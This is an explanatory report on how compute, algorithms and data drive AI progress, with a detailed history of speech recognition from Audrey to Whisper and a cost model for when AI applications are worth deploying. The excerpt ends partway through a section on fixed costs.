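# Which AI applications reach broad commercial use, and how hardware drives AI progress

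## Compute, algorithms, data and commercial use: the basic ideas

A technique in artificial intelligence (AI) can work in the laboratory for years before many people use it, so forecasters need to predict its discovery and its widespread use separately. They also want to know how much of AI's progress comes from better and cheaper computer chips and how much from better methods. Chip prices affect both use and progress, because cheaper chips make known techniques affordable to more users and let researchers test more new ideas.

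Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples. Building a neural network takes compute (the amount of calculation), algorithms (the methods that direct the calculation) and data (the text, images or recordings the network learns from). Researchers often group algorithms and data as "software" and call the chips "hardware".

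### Compute and what it costs

The unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Totals run so high that people write them as powers of ten, where 10¹⁵ means a one followed by fifteen zeros. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects from the research group Epoch AI, gives a sense of scale. An H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sells for AI work, costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over a year of constant running that comes to roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP for each dollar of the purchase price. (A large cluster does worse per dollar, since its owner also pays for cooling, networking, electricity and staff.)

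Price-performance means how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys, and it can be measured in different ways. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's speed by its inflation-adjusted price, counting only arithmetic that is accurate to about seven decimal places. This keeps old and new chips comparable but misses the faster, less precise arithmetic that newer chips offer. Epoch AI's series on chip sales adjusts for precision and weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. By that measure, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, though the series uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which can differ considerably from performance on real work.

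AI companies use compute for training, inference and experiments. Training is the calculation that sets a model's internal numbers before anyone uses it. Its cost is fixed, because the company can then copy those numbers to as many machines as it likes for free. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, so its cost recurs with every request. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas, rather than into training or running the final model.

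Trial runs are a substantial expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. For comparison, press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's inference spending for the same year at $1.8 billion. These percentages are shares of spending, and experiments may account for a smaller share of the FLOP performed because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

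Training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. A chess engine plays better if it searches more moves ahead, and a language model often does better if it works through a problem at length or produces many answers and picks the best. As a rule of thumb, *GATE* assumes that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute improves performance as much as using about 10 times more training compute. This substitution stops working after a few powers of ten, beyond which running the model longer doesn't help it do a task that is too hard for it.

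### Comparing methods by the compute they need

Improvements in AI methods are hard to compare across tasks because three more points on a law exam and a few fewer errors in a transcript have no common unit. Scaling laws let researchers measure such improvements in compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, size and data, and such formulas have predicted performance remarkably well. A researcher can fit one to an old method and estimate how much compute that method would need to match a new one.

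The ratio between the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a common measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the techniques it surveys improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

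Suppose an old method needs 400 units of compute to reach some level of error, and a new method needs only 100. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 400 divided by 100, or 4. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this gain, so a laboratory that uses 100 units with the new method has 400 units of effective compute. If the price of chips then falls by half, the same budget buys 200 units, and effective compute rises to 800.

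In *GATE*, a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars, where H is the yearly FLOP that a dollar of hardware buys and S is the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP. Doubling either H or S halves the cost. A better chip helps only those who buy it, while a better algorithm gets more effective compute from every chip already in the data centre.

All this assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale, which is not true of every improvement. In a simple scaling law, capability equals k × log(compute) + b. An improvement that raises b lifts the whole line equally, so it reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. An improvement that raises k makes the line steeper, so the reduction grows with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many AI tests on one scale, assumes in its main estimate that all progress comes through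 b, but notes that some may come through k.

An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain varies with the amount of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the measured gain from such an improvement also depends on which older method serves as the reference, so progress can look boundless against one old algorithm and absent against another. A figure such as "a gain of 4" is therefore definite only when the reference method and the amount of compute are given with it.

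Gains from data are also hard to measure when the data comes from another model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training compute gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30, which leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also helps little at the frontier, where there is no larger model to learn from.

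Software progress is any gain in what a model can do with a fixed amount of training compute, whether from better algorithms or better data. Algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better algorithms. Many older papers use "algorithmic progress" for gains from both algorithms and data.

### The hardware–software indifference curve

Some years earlier, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, illustrated the same trade-off with an indifference curve, a tool from economics. The curve is a line through all the combinations of two inputs that give the same result. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) took hardware and software as the inputs and used the board game Go as an example. MoGo, a strong program for its day, reached a certain playing strength with enough hardware for 64 simulations (trial continuations of the game). FatMan, a weak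 program, could reach the same strength, but it needed enough hardware for 1,024 simulations to make up for its poorer software.

MoGo's better software was worth a 16-fold increase in simulations, which amounts to a compute-equivalent gain. The true factor was probably smaller because, as Grace noted, each of FatMan's simulations probably took less hardware.

Grace was arguing against a common way of predicting human-level AI. The forecaster estimates how much calculation the human brain performs, extends the trend in chip prices until that much calculation becomes cheap, and adds some years for the software to catch up. This treats hardware that matches the brain as a threshold. If the indifference curve is right, there is no such threshold, and the first human-level system might use far more or far less hardware than a brain. In chess, for example, computers reached human level well before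 their hardware matched a brain, because people can write a chess program more efficient than anything evolution produced for playing chess.

How well chip trends predict the arrival of human-level AI depends on the shape of the curve. If it takes a large improvement in software to replace a little hardware, human-level AI would arrive at about the same level of hardware across a wide range of software quality, and chip trends would nearly determine the date. Chip trends would be much less useful for prediction if a small improvement in software could replace a lot of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and had seen data only for parts of the curve in chess and Go.

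AI Impacts did not treat the picture as settled. In a list of possible projects, AI Impacts' *Research topic*, the group named five ways in which it might fail:

- Hardware and software may not be measurable enough for a given "level" of each to produce a stable level of performance.
- Performance may depend strongly on other things, such as the exact kind of progress, the details of a particular program, or the training data available.
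- Different problems, and different ways of scoring them, may behave differently.
- The curves may exist but be too inconsistent to be worth reasoning about.
- The combinations open to humanity at a given time may form a complicated region, and not the simple rectangle that results if any available software runs on any available hardware.

The point about training data still looks right. The curve has no axis for data, and the Epoch AI essay argues that better data account for most recent software progress. The worry about the rectangle also seems at least partly right, because the value of a scale-dependent method changes with the hardware it runs on. Still, it is hard to dispute that software and hardware can replace each other over some range, and the idea of effective compute depends on this.

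Forecasters care about all this because it decides what counts as evidence. If hardware is the main driver of AI progress, then the price and speed of chips, which people have tracked for decades, are good evidence about future AI. If software is the main driver, chip trends tell much less, and a forecaster has to study something harder to observe. (Measured shares for each exist, with wide margins of error.)

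As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains, the researcher Ajeya Cotra began a well-known forecast by estimating how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020, and arrived at a range of more than 20 powers of ten. To turn this into dates, Cotra had to guess how fast price-performance and algorithms would improve. The original median date was around 2050. According to the Epoch AI essay, that may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

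### From laboratory result to economic effect

None of these quantities shows whether anyone uses the result. News about AI often runs together four stages that can lie years apart.

| Stage | What has happened | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | A method performs well in tests | Benchmark scores |
| Product on sale | A company sells a tool that uses the method | Trials of whether people work better with the tool |
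| Broad use | Many people or firms rely on the tool routinely | Surveys and usage records |
| Measurable economic effect | Productivity, prices, wages or employment change as a result | Economic statistics |

The division slightly modifies one that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products and applications), adoption and diffusion, and argue that AI has its impact when applications spread through the economy, not when methods improve. In slides with the same title, Narayanan matched the stages to the kinds of evidence in the table.

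Evidence that an AI application has reached one stage is weak evidence that it will reach the next. Narayanan gives the example of an AI model passing the bar exam. This is a laboratory result, and lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering bar exam questions. Similarly, a product on sale may attract few buyers, or buyers who try it only once.

In this report, an application is broadly used when many people or firms rely on it routinely. Surveys often use a looser standard and count anyone who has tried a tool. According to figures Narayanan cites, 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

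AI use can also grow quickly with little visible effect on economic statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption was rising fast among consumers and firms. But most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on economy-wide productivity so far appeared small.

The economic effects of spending on AI are different from the effects of using it. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction had raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes from extra demand, which any large building programme creates. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, described the signs of productivity gains from using AI as "debatable and not large".

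People disagree about how long the gaps between stages will last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They say many heads of AI companies hold the opposite view and expect a sufficiently advanced AI to remove these obstacles. Earlier AI techniques at least show how long the move from laboratory to routine use has taken in the past, and speech recognition has the longest and best documented record.

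## Speech recognition, from the laboratory to everyday use

In 1952 Bell Laboratories built Audrey, a machine that recognised the digits zero to nine with about 90% accuracy when its inventor was speaking. For decades afterwards, recognisers worked well only under restrictions such as a single speaker, a small vocabulary, a pause after every word, or a narrow subject. Researchers could usually relax only one or two of these restrictions at a time (Spicer, 2021, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, Computer History Museum).

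The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A tester compares the machine's transcript with a careful human one, counts the words the machine got wrong, dropped or inserted, and divides by the number of words spoken. If someone says 200 words and the machine gets 6 wrong, drops 3 and adds 1, the rate is 10/200, or 5%. The rate depends heavily on the recordings. A program that transcribes a newsreader accurately may do badly on a phone call between friends, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

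### The Carnegie Mellon systems and hidden Markov models

In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech (speech without pauses between words) from many speakers. The system only had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a restricted grammar and a single task. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, and it had to keep errors of meaning below 10%.

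Carnegie Mellon University, where the computer scientist Raj Reddy led the speech group, built four systems in these years. Hearsay-I (1972) was designed for chess because the game has a small vocabulary and strict rules. In Hearsay-II, separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning made guesses and revised one another's. James and Janet Baker's Dragon (1974) used statistics instead of rules. Harpy met DARPA's target in 1976 with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It saved a great deal of calculation by using beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial transcripts at each moment.

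Dragon's statistical method, the hidden Markov model, was the basis of speech recognition for decades. It assumes that a speaker passes through a chain of states, each corresponding roughly to part of a speech sound. At every step there is some probability of staying in the same state or moving to another, and each state tends to produce certain sounds. The states are hidden because the recogniser receives only the sound. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

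About 100 times a second, the recogniser converts a short slice of sound into a list of numbers. It then searches for the word sequence W that makes this product as large as possible:

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor comes from the acoustic model and is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The second comes from the language model and is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) gives the example of "serve as the inspiration", which is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". If the sound fits "installation" three times better, the recogniser still chooses "inspiration", because the tenfold difference in the language model is larger.

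A training algorithm estimates the probabilities from recordings. It starts with rough guesses, works out which states probably produced each slice of a recording, re-estimates the probabilities and repeats, so nobody has to mark by hand where one sound ends and the next begins.

Many experts disliked the idea because linguists knew that no natural language follows rules as simple as a Markov process, and AI researchers doubted that such a model could represent grammar or meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy reply in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the model is only an approximation and makes no assumption about language. The designer can add states to keep track of anything earlier in the sentence that matters. In practice, every level of knowledge that researchers thought a recogniser would need, from sounds up to meaning, fitted reasonably well into one large model of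 this type.

### Dictation and Dragon's design rule

The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Two years later they licensed their software to the makers of the Apricot, which became the first personal computer with speech recognition. At about the same time IBM built Tangora, an office dictation system that recognized up to 20,000 words. In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee, one of Reddy's students, combined hidden Markov models with Harpy's beam search in Sphinx-I, the first system to handle continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Training it on recordings of many different speakers made this possible.

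Dragon's first dictation product for the public, DragonDictate, cost about $9,000 in 1990 and required a pause after every word, according to *Automatic speech recognition*, a guide by the transcription company Sonix. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which Spicer calls a blockbuster, followed in 1997. It ran on home computers and transcribed continuous speech at 100 words a minute after the user trained it on their voice.

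James Baker led the development of NaturallySpeaking for 15 years. In the history he wrote with Huang and Reddy, he attributes little of Dragon's success to new algorithms with lower error rates. The company's design rule was to build the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. It chose simple algorithms that performed well for the amount of computation they used over more accurate ones that needed too much.

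Real-time speed matters a great deal in dictation. A recogniser that needs three seconds to process each second of speech finishes two minutes late after one minute of dictation, and few people would put up with that delay, however accurate the text was. The real-time rule also let Dragon sell products long before it could reach its final goal of large-vocabulary continuous dictation. These earlier products required users to pause between words, which made the search much easier because the pauses marked where each word started and stopped. As desktop computers got faster, Dragon could drop this requirement.

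### Telephone menus and the plateau of the 2000s

Telephone menus avoided the problem of a large vocabulary. Callers to an airline or bank chose from a few possible answers, so even a weak recogniser usually identified the right one. Even Fortner conceded that saying "one" into the phone worked about as well as pressing the button.

In *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* (Speech Technology, 2010), Roberto Pieraccini, an executive at the speech company SpeechCycle, wrote that hundreds of thousands of people were using spoken menus to check flights, reserve train seats, manage bank accounts and fix their internet connections. Many callers hated these menus, even though the speech recognisers were more than 90% accurate on average after engineers had tuned them on real data. A well-designed dialogue dealt with most of the remaining mistakes.

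Open conversation was much harder. The main test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists word error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004, though the test recordings were not the same each time. A developer had noticed the slowdown by 2002, writing in the LINGUIST List discussion *Accuracy in Speech Recognition* that commercial systems had reached a plateau or were very close to one, and blaming their reliance on purely statistical models.

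Fortner's essay made the same case at length in May 2010 and declared the field dead. He argued that accuracy had levelled off at about 80% in 2001, against as much as 98% for humans, and that more data and computing power no longer helped. He blamed the statistical method. The meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unusual words, and a recogniser that chooses the most probable words tends to replace them with common ones that sound similar. Attempts to add knowledge of grammar and word meanings had also failed. Programs that analysed grammar were right about 80% of the time on unrestricted text, and in 2005 Microsoft had shelved MindNet, a project to learn word meanings from dictionaries. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. Alan Turing had once suggested teaching a machine to understand speech as a route to artificial intelligence, but Fortner concluded that researchers would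 need artificial intelligence first.

The economics blog EconLog (2010) took Fortner's essay as evidence that raw computing power cannot solve complex problems. One reader, Mark Bahner, replied that Fortner had cherry-picked his chart, because the curve he chose stopped in 2002, while another curve for conversational speech ran until 2004 and was still improving. Bahner also could not believe that much faster computers would fail to improve speech recognition dramatically, even with the same software. Pieraccini also objected to the essay. He said that DARPA had redirected its funding after the attacks of September 2001, mostly towards interpreting foreign speech and text, and that thousands of researchers were still at work. He also thought Fortner had judged speech recognition by the wrong standard, since it was an imperfect tool and its makers had to find good uses for it.

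The plateau was real, although Bahner was right about the chart. Cambridge University's 19.3% error rate came from an evaluation held in 2000. More than a decade later, when computers were far faster, an elaborate system of the old type, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, still had an error rate of 17.1% on test calls from 2000. So Fortner was roughly right that more data and computing power would do little for the existing method, and Bahner's faith in hardware alone looks misplaced.

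### How neural networks ended the plateau

The solution already existed when Fortner wrote. At a 2009 workshop, researchers had presented a recogniser that used a deep neural network, which has many layers between its input and its output. On TIMIT, a small collection of recordings that speech researchers use to try out ideas, the recogniser did only slightly better than the best rival system.

The new method replaced the recogniser's acoustic model with a neural network. For each hidden state, the old model used a set of overlapping bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) to describe the sounds that state tended to produce. The network took in several consecutive slices of sound, typically 11, and estimated the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model and the search for the best words stayed much the same, so companies could adopt the network without rebuilding the rest of the recogniser.

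*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presents the shared findings of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It compares the two methods on large-vocabulary tasks, including two taken from phone users' voice searches and messages.

| Test | Hours of training speech | Error rate, old method | Error rate, deep network |
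|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversation, 2003 recordings | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Telephone conversation, 2000 recordings | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (old method: far more) | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The reduction in errors ranged from about 7% on broadcast news to about a third on telephone calls. On the calls from 2000, a network trained on 309 hours of speech also beat the old system trained on 2,000 hours.

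Researchers had already tried neural networks in speech recognition around 1990 and had some success with a single hidden layer. According to Hinton and colleagues, neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of that time were good enough to train networks with many layers on a lot of data, and a single layer gave too small an advantage to displace the established method.

The results on the 2000 telephone recordings show how much depth mattered. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 26.0%, worse than the old method's 23.6%. Adding neighbouring slices of sound to its input lowered the rate to 22.4%. A network with seven layers and about the same number of adjustable parameters reached 17.1%, and further refinements lowered that to 16.1%. Faster computers would therefore have helped the field little if researchers had kept using shallow networks.

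The deep networks still needed the hardware. GPUs made training 10 to 100 times faster and also sped up recognition. A network uses nearly all its parameters on every slice of sound, so one with 45 million parameters performs roughly 9 × 10⁹ FLOP per second of speech. That is about 30 times the number of instructions DARPA allowed in 1971, although an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same. Hinton and colleagues report that such a recogniser at first took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, which would have failed Dragon's rule. Storing the parameters less precisely and using special instructions on an ordinary processor cut this to 0.21 seconds, and using a GPU cut it to 0.066.

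Training data also mattered, particularly transcribed speech. In the Bing experiments, adding 24 hours of transcribed speech to the original 24 raised the share of sentences recognized without an error from 69.6% to 71.7%. Adding recordings without transcripts raised it only to 69.8%. In Microsoft's experiments, deep networks' lead over the old method grew with the amount of training data, even in relative terms.

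At first, nobody knew which parts of the training method mattered. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that training was too slow, even on GPUs, for them to run the experiments needed to find out. The original method began with a long preparatory stage, in which the network learned from sound alone before it saw any transcripts. This stage set off the initial breakthrough, and many thought it essential. Later tests showed that it was unnecessary if there was enough transcribed speech and researchers carefully chose the scale of the network's starting values. Deng and colleagues credited the comeback of neural networks to more layers, to sensible starting values combined with much faster hardware, and to distinguishing many more variants of each sound.

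These causes are hard to separate because each depended on the others. Progress came from a more flexible statistical model that made better use of the available data and computing power than its predecessor had. The developer on LINGUIST List and Fortner had both expected progress to require a better grasp of meaning.

### Matching human transcribers

Error rates on Switchboard then fell quickly. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers.

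To compare their system with people, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft first had to measure how accurately people transcribe speech. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but they traced the figure to a "personal communication" whose origin nobody could establish. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a transcription company, where one person typed the text and a second corrected it. One week the researchers included the test calls without telling anyone. The professionals had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%.

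The work depended on fast hardware. Training the acoustic models on a single GPU would have taken many weeks or months. Microsoft cut this to between one and three weeks by spreading the training over many GPUs and sending only a compressed form of each update between them. One of the networks took 11.7 seconds to evaluate a second of speech on an ordinary processor, but 0.15 seconds on a GPU.

IBM doubted the human figure and commissioned its own measurement. Three experienced transcribers each spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings on a first pass, and a fourth then checked their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's latest system. By this standard, computers had almost caught up with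 people on Switchboard but were far behind on CallHome.

Switchboard also made the machines look better than they were. IBM's team pointed out that 36 of the 40 people in the test calls also appeared in the training recordings, and the networks were very good at memorising how particular people speak. The CallHome speakers talked more casually than nearly everyone in the training data, and the machines lost much more accuracy than human transcribers did when the style of speech changed.

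Later in 2017, Microsoft reduced its Switchboard error rate to 5.1%, matching the best human transcriber IBM tested (*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, 2017). A companion paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), calls the human error rate a "moving target". That seems right, since the rate depends on how much time and care people take. Xiong and colleagues' system matched professionals doing routine work, which is a useful standard for buyers of transcripts, but people who try harder make fewer errors.

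People and machines made mostly similar mistakes, including errors on short words such as "and", "it" and "I". The machine's most distinctive error was to confuse "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to continue, with "uh-huh", which invites the other person to continue. This confusion accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of its error rate. Harry Shum, who headed Microsoft's AI research group, cautioned that understanding the meaning of speech would take much longer, according to the World Economic Forum's *This computer isn't perfect. So it understands speech as well as you*.

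### Beyond the standard tests

By 2022 the best published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). The researchers who achieved it had warned that most of the test speakers were also in the training data and that they had tuned their system on the test itself. Further gains on Switchboard would therefore be weak evidence of how well a recogniser handles new speakers.

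OpenAI took a different approach with Whisper, which it released the same year as a free download. It trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of recordings and matching transcripts from the internet, more than 300 times as much speech as IBM and Microsoft had used for Switchboard. OpenAI wanted a recogniser that would work on many kinds of recording without special preparation for each.

Researchers have also turned to speakers whom older tests neglected. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) examines how recognisers handle learners' accents, hesitations and false starts. The human error rate of around 5% on Switchboard may not apply to these speakers, because accented speech may be harder for human transcribers too. The reference text for spontaneous speech is also transcribed by a person, so it may contain errors.

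Speech recognisers still struggle with some simple tasks for reasons largely unrelated to the sound. The Language Log post *"Unparalleled accuracy" == "Freud as a scrub woman"* describes a test in which a person lists words beginning with F. The speaker said "fuel", "face", "fuzz", "floater", "flag", "film", "fish" and "forest", with pauses and a laugh. Google's recogniser caught "face" and "film" but replaced or omitted the rest. Its language model is suited to sentences, and a list of unrelated words provides little context for predicting the next one. The post suggests that language models adapted to such tests would make the output useful.

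### How the dated forecasts turned out

In 1976 Reddy predicted that a $20,000 system for recognising connected speech would be possible within ten years. This was too early for a commercial product. Sphinx-I recognised continuous speech from any speaker in 1987, but only in the laboratory, and DragonDictate still required pauses between words in 1990. NaturallySpeaking removed the need for pauses in 1997, 11 years after Reddy's deadline. His price estimate was much too high, since speech recognition came free with many smartphones by the time he, Huang and Baker looked back on the field.

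Ray Kurzweil, who had founded an early dictation company, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2009 people would create most of their text by dictation. The prediction was clearly wrong. Even Pieraccini, defending the technology in 2010, recommended dictation mainly to people with a physical disability or with thousands of words to dictate each day, and admitted that many others had tried it and given up. NaturallySpeaking had been on sale for 13 years by then, so a lack of available software was not holding people back.

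Pieraccini's own forecast was more accurate. He expected "some smart kid from a university somewhere" to find a better method. He gave no date, and the method was already a year old when he made the forecast.

In 2015 IBM's team extrapolated past trends and predicted human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. How well the prediction held up depends on the benchmark for human accuracy. Microsoft matched the professional transcribers' 5.9% error rate in 2016 and IBM's best transcriber in 2017. But the prediction used an older figure of 4%, and the best published result in 2022 was still slightly above that. The team was wrong to think that success would most likely take several orders of magnitude more training data, since Microsoft matched the professionals with about the same 2,000 hours of speech that IBM had used.

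Awni Hannun, a speech researcher, published a set of forecasts for 2030 in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021). Some are hard to score before the deadline:

- Most recognition will run on the user's own device, which is more private, responds faster and works without an internet connection.
- Developers will routinely adapt recognisers to individual users.
- Software will do 99% of transcription, with people checking quality and handling the difficult passages.
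- Recognisers will pass several possible transcripts to other programs, so that those programs can take account of the uncertainty.

Hannun also expected researchers to stop publishing small improvements on the standard tests. The state of Switchboard by 2022 and the newer work on non-native speakers both support this. Another prediction was that recognisers would come to depend on pretraining with untranscribed speech. Whisper, which was trained on recordings paired with text, at least shows that such pretraining is not the only way.

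Of Hannun's forecasts, the one about voice assistants has proved the least accurate. He thought they would improve only incrementally by 2030, because the obstacle had shifted from speech recognition to understanding, which meant keeping up a conversation, using its context and answering questions on a wide range of subjects. He was right about the obstacle, but language models overcame much of it within a few years and now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Hannun had himself remarked that long-range forecasts tend to be too pessimistic when progress is exponential.

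### Why accuracy and use came apart

People were using speech recognition before it reached human-level accuracy. Telephone menus spread during the years when accuracy on conversational speech stalled, because they only had to recognize a caller's choice among a few options. Google already offered voice input on phones when its best older system got about one word in six wrong. Such errors matter less in search, because a query is short and the user can see a mistake at once and try again. Dictation needs higher accuracy, since fixing a few errors per paragraph can take more time than speaking saves.

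Research systems could also become more accurate in ways that were impractical for products. Microsoft's 2016 result came from combining the output of many networks. The best single acoustic model, with the same type of language model, had an error rate of 6.4% on Switchboard, and the full combination lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, an essay on the gap between research systems and products, uses such combinations as its example of an improvement that never gets deployed. They require two to eight times as much computation, which a 1% or 2% reduction in errors rarely justifies. The best research systems also used networks that processed the recording both forwards and backwards, so they couldn't finish until the speaker had stopped, and users had to wait longer after longer utterances.

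The time from laboratory to product varied widely. The Dragon system used hidden Markov models in 1974, but continuous dictation based on them reached home computers only 23 years later. Deep networks went from their first TIMIT results to tests on live speech from Google's phone users in just three years. Companies could fit the networks into recognisers they already ran, and they already had thousands of hours of recordings to train the networks on.

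Dragon had to fit its recogniser into whatever computer the customer owned, whereas a phone could send the recording to a data centre, where the company chose the hardware and could improve the software for everyone at once. The company then used the recordings to train the next version, so each new user helped improve it. Huang, Baker and Reddy thought that this supply of data, more than any particular algorithm, gave the leading companies their advantage.

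## What makes an AI application worth using

Phone search tolerates more speech recognition errors than dictation does, because each one costs the user less. Simple accounting shows when an AI application is good enough for a given job. Using AI on a task pays when this sum is lower for the AI than for the person it would replace:

running cost + checking cost + (error rate × cost of an error)

If the AI helps a person instead, the comparison is between that person's sum with the tool and without it.

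In an invented example, a clerk does a task for $5 and gets 1% of cases wrong. A machine does it for $0.10 and gets 4% wrong, and nobody checks its work. If an error costs L dollars, the clerk costs an average of 5 + 0.01L dollars per task and the machine costs 0.10 + 0.04L. The machine is cheaper only if 0.03L is less than 4.90, or L is less than about $163. A firm whose errors cost $200 each would therefore spend less by keeping the clerk, even though the machine costs one-fiftieth as much to run.

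Now add a reviewer who costs $1.50 per task and catches three of every four machine errors.

| Cost of an error | Clerk | Machine, unchecked | Machine with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.50 | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| $163 | $6.63 | $6.62 | $3.23 |
| $1,000 | $15.00 | $40.10 | $11.60 |

The reviewer is worth paying once an error costs more than $50. The machine with a reviewer costs the firm less than the clerk however expensive errors are, because both options have a 1% error rate. This holds only if checking is much cheaper than doing the task. If the reviewer had to redo most of the work and charged $5, the firm would save nothing.

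The clerk's error rate matters as much as the machine's, and people often assume it is close to zero. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from examinations that contradicts this assumption. In the clinical examinations for one British medical qualification, differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In computing, 28 graders who shared a marking scheme hardly agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they graded the same work again.

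A university course gives a real case with most of the terms filled in. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that held oral examinations on programming exercises, with 247 students in 546 sittings. The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, or about $750 in all. Staff spent two to three hours per exercise reviewing the topics, and a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system. A human examiner would have needed about 146 hours for the examining alone. Assuming three exercises, the system saved roughly 100 hours of staff time, so it paid if an hour was worth more than about $8. (This leaves out the cost of building the system and of deciding appeals.)

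The system recorded grades without staff checking them first. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 graded results, 13 of them about the same recurring error. Relying on appeals to catch errors takes little staff time, but it probably misses errors in the students' favour, since few people appeal against a grade that is too high.

### Building costs and minimum volume

A firm also has to build or adapt a system, connect it to its other software and train its staff. These costs are much the same for ten tasks as for ten million, so the firm needs a minimum number of tasks to recover them, equal to the fixed cost divided by the saving per task. If each error in the invented example costs $50, the unchecked machine saves $3.40 per task, and a firm that spends $340,000 on building it needs at least 100,000 tasks. If each error costs $150, the saving falls to $0.40 and the minimum rises to 850,000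 tasks.

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often fixed costs rule out automation. Earlier researchers had mostly studied which tasks AI might be able to do, while this team studied which of those tasks a firm would save money by automating. They chose computer vision, the recognition of things in images, because researchers had modelled its costs in more detail than those of other kinds of AI.

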